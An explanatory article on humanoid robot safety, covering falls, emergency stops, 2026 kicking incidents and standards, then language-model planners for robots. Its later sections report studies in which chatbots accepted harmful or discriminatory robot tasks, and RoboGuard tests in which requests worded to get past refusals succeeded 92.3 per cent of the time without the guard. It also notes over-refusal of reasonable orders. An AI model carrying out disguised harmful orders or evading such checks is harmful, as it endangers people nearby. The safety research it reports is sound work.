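Unlike a parked car, a two-legged robot usually falls over if it loses power while standing, because it stays upright only by correcting its balance many times a second. An emergency stop that cuts the power stops the robot's arms and legs but can also make it fall. Switching off a humanoid is therefore safe only if it is already sitting, kneeling or lying down.

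### Why standing takes constant work

Suppose a robot weighs 70 kg, stands 1.7 metres tall and has feet that reach 10 cm in front of its ankles. Its centre of mass is about 0.85 metres above the floor, so it can lean forward about 7 degrees before its centre of mass passes its toes. The ankle motors can push it back upright up to that angle, but if it leans further, it has to take a step.

If nothing corrects a small lean, and the robot topples like a stiff, uniform rod, the lean grows as:

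θ = θ₀ × cosh(kt), where k = √(3g/2L)

Here θ₀ is the starting lean, t the time in seconds, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the robot's height. The function cosh starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. For this robot k is about 2.9 per second, so a lean of 2 degrees becomes 4 degrees after 0.45 seconds and 8 degrees after 0.7 seconds, by which time the ankles alone can no longer stop the fall.

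A walking robot also needs power to stop. To come to rest, it has to put a foot ahead of its centre of mass by roughly:

x = v√(h/g)

Here v is the robot's speed and h is the height of its centre of mass. At 1 m/s, x is about 29 cm. If someone cuts the power mid-stride, the robot can't take that last step.

### How hard a humanoid lands

The energy of the fall comes from the height of the centre of mass:

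E = mgL/2 = 70 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 580 joules

That is slightly less than the 50 kg warehouse cart had at 5 m/s. In a rod that pivots at the feet, all of this energy becomes rotation, ½Iω², where ω is the rate of rotation and I = mL²/3 is the rod's resistance to it. The head moves at ωL, which works out as:

v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

The mass cancels out of the calculation, so a lighter robot of the same height would land just as fast. The head lands faster than a ball dropped from 1.7 metres, which would reach 5.8 m/s. A fall from a 5-degree lean takes about 1.2 seconds, which gives someone nearby little time to notice and step away.

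The American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid, in September 2026. It is 180 cm tall and weighs 128.8 kg, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). By the same formula, its fall would release about 1,140 joules. The formula treats the robot as a stiff rod, but folding knees would soften the landing, and a heavy box held at chest height would add energy.

### Emergency stops that leave the motors on

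Earlier versions of Digit show how a safety device can cause a fall. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it lost communication with that controller.

Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot. This dedicated industrial computer is a runtime monitor that can step in when the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives the controller's rating as performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

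The company also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until Digit has come to rest without falling, instead of cutting power at once as a category 0 stop does, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This makes the stop fail-operational, but it also takes longer, and an arm that is about to hit someone may keep moving while the legs steady the robot. Freezing the arms immediately and letting the legs finish could solve this, although sudden arm movements can also upset the robot's balance.

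A robot that is still standing at the end of the stop can fall when the power goes off. Brakes that clamp the joints when they lose power would hold it rigid. A rigid robot with its weight over both feet stays up until someone bumps into it, but one stopped in mid-step topples. It is safer for the robot to sit or kneel before the power goes off.

If an emergency stop cut power to every humanoid in a warehouse, all the standing robots would fall at about the same time, a common-mode failure. The site's emergency button should instead trigger a controlled stop in each robot, which the robot must be able to complete without the site's network.

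### Kicks and falls in front of audiences

The best-known injuries of 2026 happened at shows where people stood close to robots doing martial arts. In early June, news outlets reported that a humanoid had kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, in north-western China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) cites a Shanghai Daily report that the boy was not seriously hurt. His mother said the staff were slow to react.

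The robot, a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, may have been under remote control. The boy's parents said staff were operating it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Lim's article for the Asia Business Daily, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (2026), reports that the boy leaned in during a spinning kick and that such shows feature programmed moves. Both accounts could be right, because an operator can press a button to start a stored kick. There is no good evidence that the robot selected the boy as a target.

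A moving foot can deliver much more force than the 100 newtons or so that Lim estimates for a G1 kick. Lim compares the kick to the impact of a 10 kg object, but 100 newtons is roughly what that object weighs at rest. If the foot and lower leg acted like a 2 kg mass moving at 5 m/s, stopping them within 5 cm would take an average of 500 newtons.

In February 2026, another G1 lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China and hit a man in the nose as it thrashed on the ground. According to Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, he appeared to be the robot's operator and had tried to stop it from tipping over, though some reports described him as a member of the audience. It is unclear whether the performance was scripted or steered live.

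The thrashing was probably automatic. Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for the rival company Booster Robotics, blamed a policy trained by reinforcement learning "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". His job gives him a reason to criticise Unitree, but Futurism notes that G1s often thrash in other videos of falls. If the training rewarded standing up quickly and the simulation contained no people, the policy would not have learned to avoid kicking them.

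Switching off the motors is a good response when a robot is already on the ground. The G1 weighs about 32 kg, according to Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), so an adult could probably drag it clear. The safety software therefore needs to detect reliably whether the robot is standing or lying down, much as Amazon's drones need to detect whether they have landed. After a fall, the robot should stay limp until a person at a safe distance allows it to get up.

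The third incident happened in Shaoxing, in eastern China, on 7 September, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026). During a demonstration, a humanoid kicked the remote control out of the hand of the developer who was operating it. He was unhurt. It is unknown whether he triggered the kick by mistake, the kick was scripted or a fault caused it. RT reports that the developers blamed either a failure in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor, but Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that nobody had publicly announced a cause.

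The developer regained control only after he picked the controller up again. He should have stood out of the robot's reach, and a second person further away should have had another stop button. A robot could also sit down automatically when nobody is holding the controller, but only if enough of its sensors and motors still work. If this robot's motion sensor was faulty, sitting might have failed as well.

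Several similar accidents suggest that crowding is a more common problem than any single fault. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes a Unitree robot that approached an audience in Shaanxi on 21 March while swinging its arms and hit a boy in the face as it spun around. At a school sports day in Xinjiang, another robot fell after children ran onto the field, then appeared to keep kicking. In both cases, a barrier between the robot and the children would have reduced the danger, even without better software.

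After a customer pushed a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, it moved towards him and made kicking motions. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) points out that programming, contact sensors or a remote operator could explain this, and that video of the incident doesn't show that the robot decided to attack him.

These videos are also weak evidence of how often humanoids hurt people. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи* (2026). As with Amazon's drones, accidents that nobody filmed may never become public.

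### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit filed in 2025 concerns injuries that the plaintiff says could happen at the American company Figure, which makes the humanoids that run Helix. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, says Figure dismissed him in September 2025 after he complained about the dangers of its robots. He alleges that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, according to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*

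Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door. Futurism adds that, by his account, the robot narrowly missed an employee. He claims that after he presented his safety plan to prospective investors, executives "gutted" it the same month Figure closed a large investment round.

Figure says it fired Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. He is seeking damages and a jury trial. Neither Thubron nor Futurism gives a measured impact force or reports a court ruling on the allegations.

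The claim about strength is plausible, since the head of a falling 70 kg humanoid can land at 7 m/s without its motors pushing. But many industrial robots are strong enough to kill, and fences and speed limits protect people from them. The allegation about the safety plan is more important than the one about skulls because it concerns whether Figure kept adequate protection in place. A record of the refrigerator incident, showing how fast the arm moved and why nothing stopped it, would be better evidence than either side's general claims.

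### Measuring a safe touch

ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people, sets contact limits by body part. It treats a brief knock differently from trapping, because a person can recoil from a knock but can't pull away when a robot is pressing their hand against a table. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, adopts this approach.

A simple model of a knock treats the body as a spring. The peak force is:

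F = v√(μk), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

In this formula, v is the closing speed, k is the stiffness of the contact in newtons per metre, and m₁ and m₂ are the effective masses of the robot and the person. Suppose a robot hand acts like a 4 kg mass, the body part acts like a 10 kg mass, and the stiffness is 30,000 N/m. At 1 m/s, the peak force is about 290 newtons. Slowing the hand to 0.5 m/s halves the force. At 1 m/s, padding that cut the stiffness by two thirds would reduce the force to about 170 newtons.

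A fall on the same body part would be much worse. The top of the falling 70 kg rod acts like a mass of about 23 kg, a third of the total, and hits at 7 m/s. The formula gives a force of roughly 3,200 newtons, about 11 times the force from the hand. These figures are rough because real tissue isn't a perfect spring, but they show that a humanoid could pass every contact test for its arms and still be dangerous because it can fall.

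Designers can also round off fingers and elbows to reduce the pressure of a contact, which costs little and helps whatever the software does.

### Sitting down, rolling and keeping away

Digit 5 deals with the problem mainly by becoming less dangerous before anyone gets close. It can step aside, stand still or sit down, depending on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", according to Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026). Earlier models had to work behind barriers, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026).

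Sitting down removes most of the fall. If it lowers Digit 5's centre of mass by 40 cm, a fall can release about 500 joules less, and a stable sitting posture needs no power. But suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to detect a person and another second to sit. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 metres in that time. The robot's head could also reach 1.8 metres in a fall, so the robot has to detect the person at least 3.6 metres away to be seated before they come within reach, which may be impossible at a blind corner.

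Sitting down also requires working legs and enough charge. Digit 5 runs for up to 90 minutes on one battery, so its software should reserve some energy for sitting. If a knee motor fails, the robot may be unable to sit just when it is most likely to fall.

Agility is still assembling the safety case for the system, and TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that the first customers will get access in the first half of 2027. Velagapudi said the sensors were of several vision-based types but declined to name them. Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in warehouses and factories, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about working among people. Bloomberg's report, carried by Claims Journal, notes that legged humanoids, including the new Digit, remain a bigger safety risk near people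 than similar wheeled machines.

A wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem because the robot stays up when the power goes off. It can still tip if it brakes too hard. The highest safe braking rate is approximately:

a = g × b/h

Here b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b at 0.3 metres and h at 0.6 metres, the braking limit is 4.9 m/s². Lifting a heavy box might raise h to 0.9 metres and cut the limit to 3.3 m/s², so the emergency brakes should allow for the load. Wheels seem the better choice for a flat warehouse floor unless the job includes stairs or other obstacles, but a robot that balances on two wheels also falls without power.

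Limits on joint force help protect people from being pushed or trapped, but a humanoid's legs have to be strong enough to carry it. When the 70 kg robot crouches with its knees 20 cm in front of its centre of mass, each knee needs about 69 newton-metres of torque. A limit below that could make the robot collapse. Its arms can have lower limits, particularly near people, although it may need them to catch itself.

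Some companies sell humanoid robots on their strength. *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Unitree's H2-X can kick in a car door and lift the front of a vehicle, and that the company intends it for security and emergency rescue. On 22 October 2026, a day after its launch, an H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip. A robot this strong needs to be kept at a distance from the public even when its joints respond correctly.

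Keeping people away is the most reliable protection at a show. The barrier has to be further from the robot than the robot is tall, because the robot may stumble forward before it falls. A 1.7-metre robot that staggers one metre with its arms stretched 40 cm beyond its head could reach 3.1 metres from where it lost its balance. Three or four metres of clear floor would probably have protected both children in the kicking and arm-swinging incidents, if the robots had stayed in their own area.

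Keeping people at a distance from robots takes up warehouse space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complained in Bloomberg's report about having to surround each of 150 robots with a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would take up almost 2,800 square metres. Agility has a commercial interest in removing the walls, but the space they would take up is a real problem.

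If a robot can't avoid falling, padding and folding its joints can soften the impact. A head moving at 7 m/s decelerates at an average of about 250 g when stopped by 1 cm of padding, but only about 50 g with 5 cm of crushable padding. If the robot first folds at the knees and hips to lower itself to half its height in a controlled way, the rod formula gives half the energy and a head speed of 5 m/s.

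A robot with a dead battery could still slow its collapse, because an electric motor resists turning when a circuit connects its windings together. The circuit would have to make that connection automatically when power fails. Engineers would also need to test falls in many directions, since a robot that folds well when it falls forwards may stay rigid when it falls backwards.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasises collision avoidance, flexible mechanisms, and control that handles broken hardware and falls. These methods work best together. For example, a warehouse robot could keep its distance from people while walking fast, sit when someone approaches, and carry padding in case it fails to sit.

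### Standards and laws for robots that balance

Each existing standard covers only part of the problem. In its proposal for a new standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) noted that its rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots and that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around. ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply in industrial settings. Melonie Wise, then at Agility, told Tech Briefs that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots".

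The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The category includes two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. A standard based on how robots stay balanced seems more useful than one for "humanoids", because robots without a human shape can also fall on people.

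In September 2026 a committee was still reviewing the draft. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, said the aim was to publish it around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This would allow solutions such as sitting, wheels or padding, but it makes the tests more important, and companies that sell the robots are helping to write those tests.

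The standard would not have covered any of the three main incidents of 2026. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots that rely entirely on an operator to control their speed and direction. Show organisers will need other rules, even if manufacturers follow this one.

In the European Union, the new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, and duties under the AI Act follow later. Perlo and colleagues doubted that the regulation suited general-purpose robots. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. If ISO keeps to its timetable, manufacturers will have to comply with the regulation for about 16 months before the standard is available.

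In February 2026 China released a national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts, according to Qazinform's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI*. China's industry ministry has since announced a consultation on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. 24 Chasa reports that the draft would limit emotional interaction, protect personal data and give every robot a unique, tamper-resistant identity number. The provisions it lists don't include limits on force or rules for falls.

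An identity number could help after a robot accident, though it can't prevent a fall. If investigators traced a kick to a faulty get-up policy, they could use a register to find other robots from the same manufacturer and the people responsible for them. The register would be much more useful if it also recorded each robot's software version, because two robots of the same model can behave differently after an update.

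## Language models that give robots their orders

A humanoid that keeps its balance and touches people gently can still hurt someone if it carries out the wrong order. Many newer robots get their orders from a large language model that acts as a planner. It turns a request such as "clear the table" into a list of steps, and other software, often a vision-language-action model, moves the joints.

### How a planner turns words into steps

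A developer gives the planner a list of functions it may call, such as "go to this place" or "inspect this object". With Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, developers can list action models and navigation programs as tools (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The planner processes live video, calls the tools in order and tracks whether each step has worked. In one demonstration, it directed Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch a snack.

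An older method, SayCan, makes the choice of each step easier to follow. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, describe how it scores every action the robot knows:

score = P(useful) × P(success)

The language model estimates how likely each possible action is to help with the request, and a second estimate gives how likely the robot is to manage it from where it is. The robot multiplies the two estimates and takes the action with the highest score. If someone has spilled a drink, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and "fetch the mop" 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the robot reaches for the sponge. Neither estimate measures danger, so the sponge's score may stay the same even if it is lying beside a lit gas burner.

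### Harmless words in a dangerous room

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful text, such as instructions for building a bomb. This works fairly well because the danger is usually apparent from the words. Whether a robot's action is dangerous often depends on the objects and people around it. Putting a soft toy on the stove is harmless when the stove is cold, and serving peanuts is fine unless a guest has an allergy.

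A robot can also be wrong to refuse an order just because it sounds dangerous. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an order to pick up a chainsaw and cut a table leg, which is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

*GuardianBench* (2026) isolates this problem by keeping the picture of a scene the same and changing the instruction. The model gets no list of hazards and has to decide whether to act or refuse before the robot moves.

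Progress in avoiding harmful text doesn't guarantee progress on physical safety, or the reverse. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 that the planner follows the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. It reports significant gains only on tests of physical safety.

### Four chatbots and 31 harmful tasks

Azeem and colleagues, from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each one that it controlled a robot with arms, a vision system and the ability to talk to people, then asked it to rate a list of tasks. The list mixed harmless tasks, such as making coffee and washing dishes, with 31 harmful ones, such as theft, blackmail, poisoning and domestic abuse. Four of the 31, including sorting people into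 criminals and non-criminals by appearance, were also impossible to do properly.

| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 (26%) | 17 (55%) |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 (3%) | 4 (13%) |
| Gemini | 3 (10%) | 7 (23%) |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 (32%) | 13 (42%) |

All four chatbots accepted an order to take a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, away from its user. This was Copilot's only failure in the first column. The order didn't mention the user's consent, and without that consent the robot would leave the person stranded. Wording also affected which tasks the chatbots accepted. All four rejected a task that named "sexual predation", but two accepted one that described taking pictures of a shower room.

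The first column is the better measure. A robot with arms can steal a wallet, so a chatbot that rates theft as feasible may be right. Azeem and colleagues count that rating as a failure because they want a robot to treat harmful tasks as outside its abilities. The feasibility ratings also came from a version of the test that didn't ask whether the task was acceptable. When the researchers added that question, wrong decisions fell from about a fifth of all tasks to about an eighth.

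Another part of the study tested GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, for discrimination by comparing the probabilities each model gave to different answers when a prompt mentioned someone's personal characteristics. When the task was to choose someone to cook dinner, GPT-3.5 almost always favored a non-disabled person over a disabled person, whatever the disability.

The study, published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025, scored written ratings and word probabilities. No robot moved in either part, although The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren't ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025) describes robots responding to instructions in kitchens and homes. A real robot might have failed to carry out a harmful plan, or harmed someone while carrying out a harmless one.

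The failure rates are also a poor guide to the models of 2026, and each chatbot rated each task only once per version of the test. The study's pass mark is still useful because a single dangerous answer counts as a failure, much as one failed critical part would ground a new aircraft. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, a model that rejected all 31 tasks could still accept up to about one in ten similar ones. The researchers want independent certification before such models control robots, which seems reasonable for robots that work with people who can't easily get away from them.

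### ASIMOV: hospital records turned into tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognize everyday physical dangers. For the first version, in March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues started with pictures of homes and offices. A model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edited the picture to match. The model then wrote several situations for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. Other questions came from hospital injury reports. People voted on which instructions were undesirable.

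The best result, 84.3 per cent agreement with the human labels, came from giving the model a "constitution", a set of written rules that another model had generated from the scenarios.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures, each paired with a limit on what the robot may do. In one written scenario, based on a real case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity and work out whether a proposed action would help.

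The main scores, from September 2025, were:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury from text | 92.3% correct (average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Judge from text whether the risk is severe | 88.7% correct (same average) |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct (top models) |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% correct (top models) |
| Respect the robot's physical limits in a picture | 38.6% to 75% violations |

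The models were much better at recognising a danger than at judging how an action would affect it, which is harder and more useful for a planner. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. In the picture test, the model had to point only to objects the robot could lift, given a limit such as 10 kg per arm. Models made the most mistakes about what a gripper could hold securely.

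Gemini 2.5 Pro also misjudged the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury, by about 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 75 cm in that time.

Later results are better but harder to compare. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a blog post by the data-labelling company Labellerr, reports that Google's earlier robot planners beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6 per cent on written injury scenarios and 10 per cent on video ones. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 improves further at following physical limits and detecting people nearby. They also found that it identifies the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 30 ml a second, stopping that late would add about 29 ml to a full cup.

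The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with ER 2. It tests whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This is closer to a planner's real job than answering multiple-choice questions. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls the test necessary but insufficient because it doesn't certify the whole machine or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

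### Scoring a plan by carrying it out

A model that answers every safety question correctly can still act unsafely, for example by leaving the stove on. *CAPSafe* (2026) therefore runs household plans in a simulator that tracks the state of the room in text and covers 41 causes of hazards. Strong models detected unsafe actions accurately when given a detailed description of the surroundings, but they had trouble completing long tasks safely, especially when the hazards were severe.

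Each step of a plan matters because, in an average of 67 per cent of the unsafe tasks, the danger arose only while the plan was running. In 19 per cent the danger was present only afterwards, and in the other 14 per cent it was present both during and after. Inspecting the room only at the end would therefore have missed two thirds of the unsafe tasks. For example, if a robot carries a pan of hot oil over a toddler and puts it down safely, the kitchen looks fine afterwards.

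According to *EMBGuard* (2026), IS-Bench, an earlier benchmark with 161 household scenes in a 3D simulator, can check the scene before every action. One task is to pour tea near a power strip. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses these scenes and counts a run as safely successful only if the robot achieves both the task goal and the safety goal. Otherwise, a robot could get a perfect safety score by doing nothing.

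In IS-Bench, instructing models to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the job, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Feng and colleagues point out that resetting a simulation doesn't show whether a real robot would recover from a mistake. Because CAPSafe supplies the state of the room as text, it doesn't test whether a camera would have detected the toddler.

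### RoboGuard, step by step

Researchers have induced robots run by language models to accept dangerous orders and have found weaknesses in commercial robots that would allow remote takeover. RoboGuard, a defence against dangerous orders, checks the planner's output before the robot acts on it. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe how it works:

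1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes a few general rules and lists the robot's functions. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves, its sensors build a map of places and objects, including people.
3. A second language model reads the rules and the map and writes constraints for the present scene. It never receives the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence it directly.
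4. An ordinary program checks the planner's steps against the constraints.

The constraints are in linear temporal logic, a formal language for what must or must not happen over time. If the map shows a construction area in region 4, the second model might write:

G(!goto(region_4))

G means "always" and ! means "not", so the robot may never go there. A doorway needs a different constraint, because the robot has to pass through it without blocking it:

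G(goto(door) → F(!goto(door)))

F means "eventually". If the robot goes to the door, it must later go somewhere else.

The program turns the constraints into a state machine, a chart of permitted and forbidden states, and traces the plan through it step by step. Suppose the plan is to go to region 1, then go to region 4, then inspect a crate. The first step leads to a permitted state. The second leads to a forbidden state that no later step can undo, so the plan fails.

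Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm is simpler. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. If it fails, the program returns the safety constraints instead, so the robot may need a new plan to do the harmless part of the job.

The check is mathematically guaranteed to enforce the constraints, but they may not be the right ones. Most failures in the tests happened because the second model left something out. It sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

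### What RoboGuard stopped

The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including hitting a person and blocking an emergency exit, in simulated offices and outdoor areas. The planner was based on GPT-4o.

| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe task | 100% carried out | 100% carried out |
| Harmful task, stated openly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful task, worded to get past refusals | 92.3% | 2.3% |
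| Same, by an attacker who can see RoboGuard's workings | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The planner already refused almost every openly harmful request, so RoboGuard helped mostly by stopping disguised ones. On a real wheeled robot, it blocked all 35 disguised requests, all of which had succeeded without it. By the 3/n rule, blocking 35 out of 35 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger because the 35 were reworded requests for the same seven behaviours.

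The researchers concentrated on deliberate misuse, so these tests are weaker evidence about innocent requests in dangerous rooms. The safe tasks were easy, such as counting chairs or finding somewhere to sit, so they don't show how often RoboGuard would block a legitimate job that involves a knife or a restricted area.

Ravichandran and colleagues found that each check adds one call to a language model and about 4,330 tokens (pieces of text), but they don't convert this into seconds. If 500 of those tokens were output and the model generated 100 a second, the check would take at least five seconds. That is tolerable before a robot sets off, but a robot already moving at 1 m/s would travel five metres in that time. Skipping the second model's written reasoning would save time, but in one test this raised the rate of successful attacks from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent.

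RoboGuard also can't protect anyone who isn't on the map. In one real-world test, the planner received an order to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first because the map was empty, then blocked the approach once the robot had detected someone. If the camera had missed the person, there would have been no constraint to enforce. The constraints cover actions such as "go to region 4" but not speed or force, so a robot could follow an approved route too fast to stop in time. The robot still needs a runtime monitor for its movements.

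In these tests, the planner and the second model were both GPT-4o, so both could fail in the same way (common-mode failure). Hiding the user's request from the second model protects it from manipulation, but not from gaps in knowledge that it shares with the planner. If GPT-4o didn't know that two cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, the planner could propose mixing them and the second model could approve the plan.

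### Better models or a check outside them

There is good evidence that better models help. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones on ASIMOV-2.0, and giving models more time to reason reduced violations of the robot's limits. A robot planner that Jindal and colleagues trained on just 200 extra examples had fewer violations than any of the major models they tested. But the examples came from the same process as the test, so some of the gain may not carry over to real kitchens.

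The need for those examples suggests that general progress isn't enough. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) concludes from the same results that models need targeted training as well as scale to understand physical safety. Robots also tend to need small, fast models on board, and those were usually weaker.

The stronger argument for an outside check is the reliability a fleet needs. Suppose a household robot receives one potentially dangerous order a week and its planner handles 99 per cent of these orders correctly. One robot would make a mistake about once every two years, but a fleet of 10,000 would make 100 a week. An outside check that caught 95 per cent of these mistakes would leave five a week, provided its errors were independent of the planner's.

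*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's layers of protection, in which the model reasons about safety and separate low-level systems handle jobs such as collision avoidance. Parada reports that ER 2 can safely stop a robot when someone comes too close. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Agility's Digit, by contrast, has a separate safety controller with a safety rating.

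The case for an outside check is strongest for limits that engineers can state in advance, such as speed, force and forbidden areas. A separate controller can enforce these even if the planner has accepted a dangerous order. It could also limit the harm from a remote takeover, provided the intruder couldn't change the controller's settings.

Common-sense dangers are harder to handle outside the model, because nobody can list them all. RoboGuard relies on a language model to recognise them, so a better model would improve it. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests models as detectors of unsafe robot actions, separately from planning, which would help designers choose a guard that makes different mistakes from the planner. For the worst household dangers, a physical barrier may be simpler than either model. If a robot can't open the medicine cupboard, its planner doesn't have to recognise every pill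 that could poison a child.
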